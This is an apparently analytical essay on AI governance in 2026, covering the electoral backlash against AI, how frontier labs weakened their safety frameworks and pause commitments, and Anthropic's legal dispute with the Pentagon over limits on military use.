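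Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits anger about data centres. Opponents of data centre development also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But only 1% of voters in a post-election poll said AI drove their vote, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a Newsweek event (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). When the same poll asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

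AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the vote. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, whose large donors include Brockman, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

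Much of the public pressure on AI companies has little to do with whether their models are safe. A company can calm people who are angry about data centres by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else, without changing how it tests its models.

### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

Companies may tighten their own rules to try to avoid harsher ones. If voluntary restraint would cost the industry $1 billion and a strict law $20 billion, restraint pays for itself when it lowers the chance of the law by more than five percentage points. If Congress is certain to do nothing, or certain to pass the law anyway, restraint gains the companies nothing. The motive is strongest when legislation is possible but avoidable, which fairly describes the situation in September 2026.

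In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) discusses the weekend when the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed slower development. He suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. The timing is consistent with Berkowitz's explanation, but also with others, including real alarm at the summer's break-ins.

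Voluntary restraint meant to prevent legislation has two weaknesses. If the law never comes, every company benefits, including any that did nothing to prevent it, so each would prefer that its rivals exercise the restraint. A well-publicised promise may also prevent a bill as effectively as an expensive change in testing, as critics of ethics washing have long complained.

### Do the companies create the fear?

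Some critics think that executives shape public opinion instead, by frightening people, and then benefit from the rules that follow. Warnings also advertise how powerful a company's products are. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for restraint would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election ploy. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example through requirements that large companies can afford and small rivals can't.

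Law professor Nathaniel Persily gave this view some support at the Newsweek event. He linked voters' frustrations to their long-standing distrust of technology companies and to executives' warnings about jobs and other risks. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, described the industry's message to legislators as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

The polls suggest that September's warnings, at least, did not change public opinion much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October. People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own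 (33%), although the executives' warnings were about rogue agents. But executives have been giving such warnings for years, and earlier ones may have had more effect. The warnings could also influence legislators without changing public opinion.

An experiment could test whether warnings from AI executives create public fear of AI. Researchers would show some people a warning from an AI executive, others the same warning from an independent scientist, and others no warning, then compare how worried each group was and which rules it supported.

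Lobbying records would be better evidence of motive. A company that uses fear to gain an advantage would probably support rules that burden smaller rivals and quietly oppose those that would cost it most, such as liability for harm caused by its models. A company responding to pressure from voters would probably take precautions against whatever voters are angry about, then relax them after an election or once a bill has failed. Restraint that continues when no bill is pending, and that loses the company significant sales, would be hard to explain by either motive.

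## Which safety commitments gave way to competition?

In a pause commitment, an AI company promises to stop training or releasing a model if the model reaches a stated level of danger before adequate safeguards are ready. This is about the most expensive safety promise a company can make, because keeping it means losing sales while rivals carry on. Anthropic made the first pause commitment in 2023. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

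### The first wording

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. The policy allowed Anthropic to judge how much danger a model added by comparing it with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models. Anthropic wrote that allowing that last comparison could start a "race to the bottom".

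Anthropic softened the promise in October 2024. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately put in place, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve temporary measures. It still promised to pause training in some cases. Anthropic wrote in its change log that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, found that Anthropic's account of the changes did not mention the softer wording.

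By May 2025, Anthropic had also accepted an excuse it once ruled out, that competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in which the company said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, since its own model would then add little to the total risk.

### Clauses about competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a competitor-contingent clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals proceed without it. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that the rival's model would already have made the world more dangerous, and that OpenAI's safeguards could then do less to reduce the danger.

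OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the rival had really done this, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition allows large cuts. If a rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests, a company that blocks 90% could drop to 25% and still meet it. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent such a cut, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

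In February 2025, Google DeepMind similarly argued that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on what others did. In September it went further, allowing itself to consider how much risk a model added beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The same revision made a key threshold vaguer, although Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The old version described AI that sped up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024, and the new one dropped both the number and the dates.

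Meta changed its rule for releasing high-risk models in April 2026, but the change may matter less than it first appears. The old framework ruled out releasing a model at the "High" risk level. Meta can now release one if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" and will withstand attack. But Meta was also supposed to reduce the risk to moderate under the old framework, so the two rules could lead to the same decision. Meta stated the change plainly in its change log but gave little explanation for it.

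None of the four companies has formally withdrawn its Seoul promise to hold back a model if it can't keep the model's risks below its own threshold. But a company that sets its threshold relative to its rivals can keep that promise even as the total risk grows.

### Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the company's promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

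An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
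- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it cannot yet match their precautions.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix on competitors. Under it, Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. In Bicchieri's terms, the company has written down a conditional preference for caution, with a threshold that is met only if every close rival is also cautious.

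Conditional promises worked well in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, which is a reasonable argument for them. But everyone in that model knows who has committed, whereas Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported.

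Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became more dangerous, but American politics had moved towards growth and competitiveness. Finally, one company may be unable to achieve the strictest security it might need, against the most capable government hackers. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called such security "currently not possible".

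Competition was therefore one of several reasons, and Anthropic was acting on a forecast. It wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued development.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the four companies' changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' documents. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only if it thinks overall risk won't rise much, and Anthropic says it will explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but both companies make these judgements themselves.

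Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

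Some readers of Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong were angry. One wrote that Anthropic employees had used that image with them more than a dozen times and had told them to hold the company to the policy. This reader argued that if the promise had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have said so in the policy. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of that and had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically.

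Both sides have a point. The 2023 policy included a formal process for changing it, but Anthropic attached no condition about rivals to its promise to pause. Either way, a promise that a company can withdraw before it requires any sacrifice gives rivals little reason to rely on it. In Askell and colleagues' terms, it does little to raise rivals' estimate of p, the chance that the company will be responsible.

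The harder disagreement is about whether a pause by one company would help. Any company can make Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, and if all of them accept it, nobody pauses, even if all would prefer to. Critics on LessWrong thought Anthropic should at least have told the public loudly that competition was forcing it to give up something valuable, and should have campaigned for a pause by everyone. Karnofsky thought there was too little political will for that, and that overreaching could be harmful. In February 2026, neither side could cite an actual pause as evidence.

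### Counting the changes

Zhu tried to count every change between successive framework versions, because famous promises are a poor sample of what companies revise. The study covers 12 pairs of versions from seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu recorded new commitments separately.

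A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is a material weakening, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu recorded the commitment as weakened.

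Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. These changes are still the majority when the 54 mixed cases are left out (70%) or when any one company is left out (67% to 78%).

However, the 306 changes exclude the commitments that companies left alone. Zhu traced roughly 540 commitments in all, of which about 43% became weaker, 14% became stronger, and 43% did not materially change. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as gains, stronger and new commitments outnumber weakened ones by about 250 to 230.

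| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Weakenings not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 63% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 100% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 77% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 55% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 100% |

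A third of all the additions came from Meta's 2026 revision, and the entries are not equally important. Microsoft's decision to discuss improving its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause a training run. I would therefore not put much weight on the balance of 250 to 230, but it does show that companies add commitments as well as delete them.

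### What companies told their readers

Zhu also asked whether readers could learn from a company's own account of a revision, such as a change log or a blog post, that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Companies published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. Readers who relied only on companies' accounts would have missed 70% of the weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of the strengthenings (28 of 54).

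Many of those misses were vague mentions rather than complete omissions. Microsoft said it was "adjusting the update cadence", without saying that it would review its framework half as often. If vague mentions are not counted as misses, the figures fall to 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to omit a strengthening entirely as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

Zhu thinks two explanations from the sociology of organisations may both apply. The first is that people who write a change log describe the revision they had in mind, theme by theme, and miss individual commitments that changed with it. This would leave uneven gaps in the log, but it wouldn't make weakened commitments harder to spot than strengthened ones. The second explanation, decoupling, would have that effect, because an organisation that wants to look responsible has reason to describe what it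 adds more clearly than what it loosens. The writers may also have been proud of the new parts.

Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, assisted with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. When other Claude models recoded a sample, they largely agreed with Zhu about which commitments had weakened, but agreed less about which changes the company had announced. The coding method therefore casts more doubt on the gap between 70% and 52% than on the finding that most changes were weakenings.

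These figures don't show that competition caused any of the changes, because Zhu recorded what companies changed but not why. Companies name rivals as the reason in only a few commitments, such as the competitor-contingent clauses.

### Why the text may not match the practice

A company can weaken its framework on paper while its testing improves. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter cycle had forced its teams to keep running evaluations when they should have been improving them. A longer interval counts as a weakening under Zhu's rules, but it may have led to better tests. Stelling and colleagues add that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes.

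The threat of a fine in California may have encouraged companies to delete details they still follow, or to move them to a separate compliance document. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to such a document in weaker form, and didn't mention the move in its account of the revision. Zhu counted such moves as losses, but they made up only eight of the 230 changes.

Safety practices can also get worse while a company's written commitments stay the same. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. Comparing versions of OpenAI's framework would not have revealed this change.

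### Late and missing system cards

System cards are easier to check, because anyone can compare the date of a card with the date of the launch. Several companies missed that deadline in 2025:

- OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a model card about three weeks later. It described the first release as experimental.
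- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google that August of breaking its Seoul commitments. These are well-known exceptions among many releases, so they can't show how common late system cards were, but they do show companies testing the limits of the expectation. Google and OpenAI argued that the rule did not apply to the release in question, without rejecting the rule itself. That they offered an excuse at all suggests they thought people cared about system cards.

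In the earlier example of five companies, two launches without a card were enough to start a slide, but that didn't happen here. Three of these four products eventually got a card, and California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026. The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so companies can no longer decide for themselves which models count.

### Practices that lasted

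The basic practice of publishing a safety framework has also lasted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that followed Anthropic's example.

Some safeguards have remained in use. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for its most capable models, including software that screens requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It kept these protections when it rewrote its safety policy, and says some rivals have adopted similar filters. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

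Companies sometimes strengthened safety frameworks they had previously weakened. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, whereas its previous revision had weakened more than it strengthened.

Most of these practices take staff time or computing power, but none requires a company to hold back a finished product while a rival sells one. Anthropic says the protections it turned on in 2025 came at a reasonable cost. The pause fared worse, even though the experts surveyed in 2023 strongly approved of it. Unlike the other practices, it would slow a company down in the race with its rivals.

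### How standards slip without bad intent

A company's standards can fall without its executives deciding to be reckless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the disaster, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Managers were also under pressure because the launch schedule had already slipped. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. Earlier, someone would have had to prove that the launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

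Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A practice that once broke a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong so far. The people involved can be competent and sincere throughout.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. They identify four mechanisms, which they illustrate with *Challenger* and two other disasters:

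- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, as the launch schedule did at NASA.
- False assurance lets people treat past success as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, simply because an organisation divides up its work. At Three Mile Island, operators had handled small faults informally for years, and nobody put the warnings together.
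- Oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. The regulator's managers overruled their own engineers, who had raised concerns about the process.

AI companies compete hard, and each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve. Safety researchers may not be present when executives decide on a launch. Companies also set their own safety thresholds and mostly test their own models. Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards a catastrophe.

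### Does the argument hold up?

All three cases ended in disaster, which makes them a poor guide to how dangerous the four mechanisms are. Suppose 90% of organisations doing risky work show all four mechanisms, and the mechanisms have no effect on accidents. Three disasters picked at random would still all show the four mechanisms 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To learn whether the mechanisms cause accidents, researchers would have to study organisations that had no accident just as closely.

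Barkett and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and say that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which they take as a sign that the problem is general. But if nearly every such organisation drifts and few have catastrophes, finding drift at an AI company is weak evidence that it is heading for a catastrophe.

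American nuclear power is a partial comparison. After Three Mile Island, the same utilities kept running many of the same reactors without another accident like it. They still wanted to keep their plants running, but INPO now inspected them and their regulator was stricter. This suggests that organisations can interrupt the drift, and it supports Barkett and colleagues' recommendation that safety staff and outside evaluators be independent of the people who want to launch. But this is only one industry, and it has little competition.

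The theory also explains some changes in AI better than others. Anthropic's leaders explained at length why they dropped its unilateral pause and defended the decision against critics, so it was a deliberate response to a collective action problem, whether or not it was wise. Drift better explains the small changes that no change log mentioned, such as when OpenAI turned a commitment to continue outside research and government access into something it could do at its discretion.

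Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning. A company that is learning would revise its policies after new findings about safety, whereas one that is drifting would revise them after competitive events and further entrench its clauses about rivals. So far, the evidence from the clauses leans towards drift, since Anthropic rejected the argument from rivals' models in 2023 and had built part of its policy around it by 2026. The timing of revisions will be harder to use as evidence, because rivals release important models so often that almost any revision follows one.

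A change Anthropic made in May 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company weakened a commitment because of competition or because it had learned more about the risk. Days before first applying its stricter security standard, Anthropic removed the requirement to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Its published reason was that the main danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by one of a few insiders would add little to that danger. Anthropic may have learned this from studying the threat, but a company that could not meet the old standard in time for a launch might also have talked itself into the same view. Only a record of what its staff knew and argued about that month could settle which explanation is right.

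## What happened when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on use?

AI companies also loosened their bans on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of the year it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, which dated from the Project Maven protest and included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Two senior Google executives explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

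These reversals resemble the slide in the example of the five companies. But the companies were also responding to the same events, including the war in Ukraine and growing Pentagon spending on AI, so each might have changed its policy without being influenced by the others. The bans were weak norms to begin with, because each company had written its own and neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments mentioned military use.

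American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

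### From a contract term to a blacklist

The Pentagon first asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude in September 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things with information about Americans that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not rule out the uses that worried him.

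On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told Anthropic to accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

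Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

The two sides kept talking even then. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the designation later that day. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

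### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It did not ask either court to make the Pentagon buy Claude.

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in late March. Her order explicitly left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier (Lin, 2026). Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and one designation.

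Lin relied partly on what the government had conceded. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had suggested that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery and disable it. By August the government accepted that Anthropic had no such access, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government still claimed that officials could not trust Anthropic, based largely on the company's hostility in the press.

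The appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the other law, refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

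The appeals court disagreed with Lin partly over the wording of the two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the second law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought that was enough. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic. Lin thought it was punishing the company for criticising the government, while the majority thought it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

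On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Anthropic is still shut out of Pentagon contracts, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but they can use it elsewhere.

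### Should a supplier decide?

The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon.

Commanders also need to know that a system will work in the middle of an operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful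 uses, though he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Anthropic accepted much of this too. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The limits were also only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's version of Claude and could not see how the Pentagon was using it, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the agreement.

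The democratic argument is stronger against the limit on surveillance than against the limit on weapons. How much the state may watch its citizens is a political question, and a company that settles it by contract is doing Congress's job. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is closer to an engineering question, and the manufacturer may know more about it than the customer. But neither argument for letting officials decide explains why the Pentagon needed to do more than buy from someone else. Lin made the same point in March, arguing that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude.

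### What OpenAI agreed to

Altman said that OpenAI had the same two limits as Anthropic and that the Pentagon had accepted them. Neither company's full contract is public, but OpenAI has published extracts from its own, and the court records describe Anthropic's terms.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most national security work, with two uses prohibited | All lawful purposes |
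| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safeguards in the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

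The clauses on weapons differ most. OpenAI's applies only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon's main directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can allow weapons that select their own targets. The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive, although OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when the contract was signed. Anthropic's clause would have prohibited weapons that select their own targets even where the Pentagon's rules allowed them.

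On surveillance, the two companies ended up closer together. OpenAI's first version mostly referred to existing law, which Amodei thought inadequate. After several days of criticism, OpenAI added wording that covers deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government bought from commercial sellers. The new clause is in one way broader than Anthropic's, because it isn't limited to mass surveillance. However, because it uses the word "intentional", it may not cover information about Americans that the government collects while looking for something else.

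OpenAI was arguably in a better position on enforcement, since a company that runs its own safeguards has some chance of noticing misuse. Altman admitted that he had rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI might have offered weaker terms, or published none, if Anthropic's refusal had not drawn so much attention to these two uses. Still, within hours of the deadline, OpenAI gave the Pentagon the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic had refused.

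### What investors, rivals and staff did

Some of Anthropic's investors urged the company to calm the dispute, according to press reports in March. Others said nothing in public or saw little harm in it. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, under 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion at the time. Hegseth's order to contractors was a larger danger to investors. Google and Amazon each owned at least 10% of Anthropic, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the order might have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

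A group of investors and foundations with social aims, including the Omidyar Network and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, supported Anthropic in the Washington court. Such investors already favour responsible conduct, so their support is weak evidence of what the big funds thought.

Rivals mostly acted through their trade associations. Four technology groups filed a brief backing Anthropic's challenge (Industry Trade Associations, 2026): TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. Their members include companies that compete with Anthropic. An association lets a company object without being named, which matters if the Pentagon is a customer. Microsoft, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, went further and filed its own brief in San Francisco.

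All these companies had a reason to object that was unrelated to AI safety. If the Pentagon can blacklist a supplier over a contract term, it could do the same to any of them. Their support is good evidence that they shared an expectation about how the government should treat suppliers, but weak evidence that they thought Anthropic's two limits were right. None of them is known to have turned down Pentagon work in sympathy.

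Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI went further, signing an open letter that asked their employers to stand by the same two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket shows that OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities on 13 March and again in April. Employees rarely support a competitor in court, so these filings suggest that some AI researchers see the limits as a rule for their profession rather than one company's policy.

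OpenAI's staff got less than the Project Maven protesters had, because the company kept its contract, though it improved the wording. Some users left for Claude in the same few days as the staff campaign, so it is hard to say which had more influence on the amendment.

In the Washington case, groups as different as Catholic theologians, former military chiefs and 149 former judges filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic on 22 April. The government had one supporting brief, which Thayer filed the next day, but it won the case.

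### How much did Anthropic give up?

Losing the agreement cost Anthropic little, but after Hegseth's ultimatum the company knew that refusing might cost it much more. Anthropic later gave the court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. The company's sales still grew quickly and it went public successfully, though it warned investors in its prospectus of further political backlash. Nobody can tell how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

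Anthropic therefore kept a costly commitment under pressure, which companies have rarely done with AI safety promises. The commitment fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm less well. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. A company that followed the rule only because its rivals did would have had good reason to give in. Anthropic behaved more like company C in the earlier example, which carried on alone.

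Anthropic's new safety policy took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. It dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, because rivals would not follow. Within three days, Anthropic had refused to drop its two limits on use, even though rivals would not follow those either. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic could lose every Pentagon contract and still train its next model on schedule, while a pause would delay it.

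The limits were also narrow. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic's other military work. Court records show that the company was willing to support offensive cyber operations, and Amodei wrote that it had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael's memorandum disputed this, saying that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the exchange had been misunderstood. Michael's account, if correct, would mean that the company had more doubts about its military work than it admitted in public. If Anthropic was right, someone who thinks AI companies should stay out of war would find little to admire in its position beyond the two limits.

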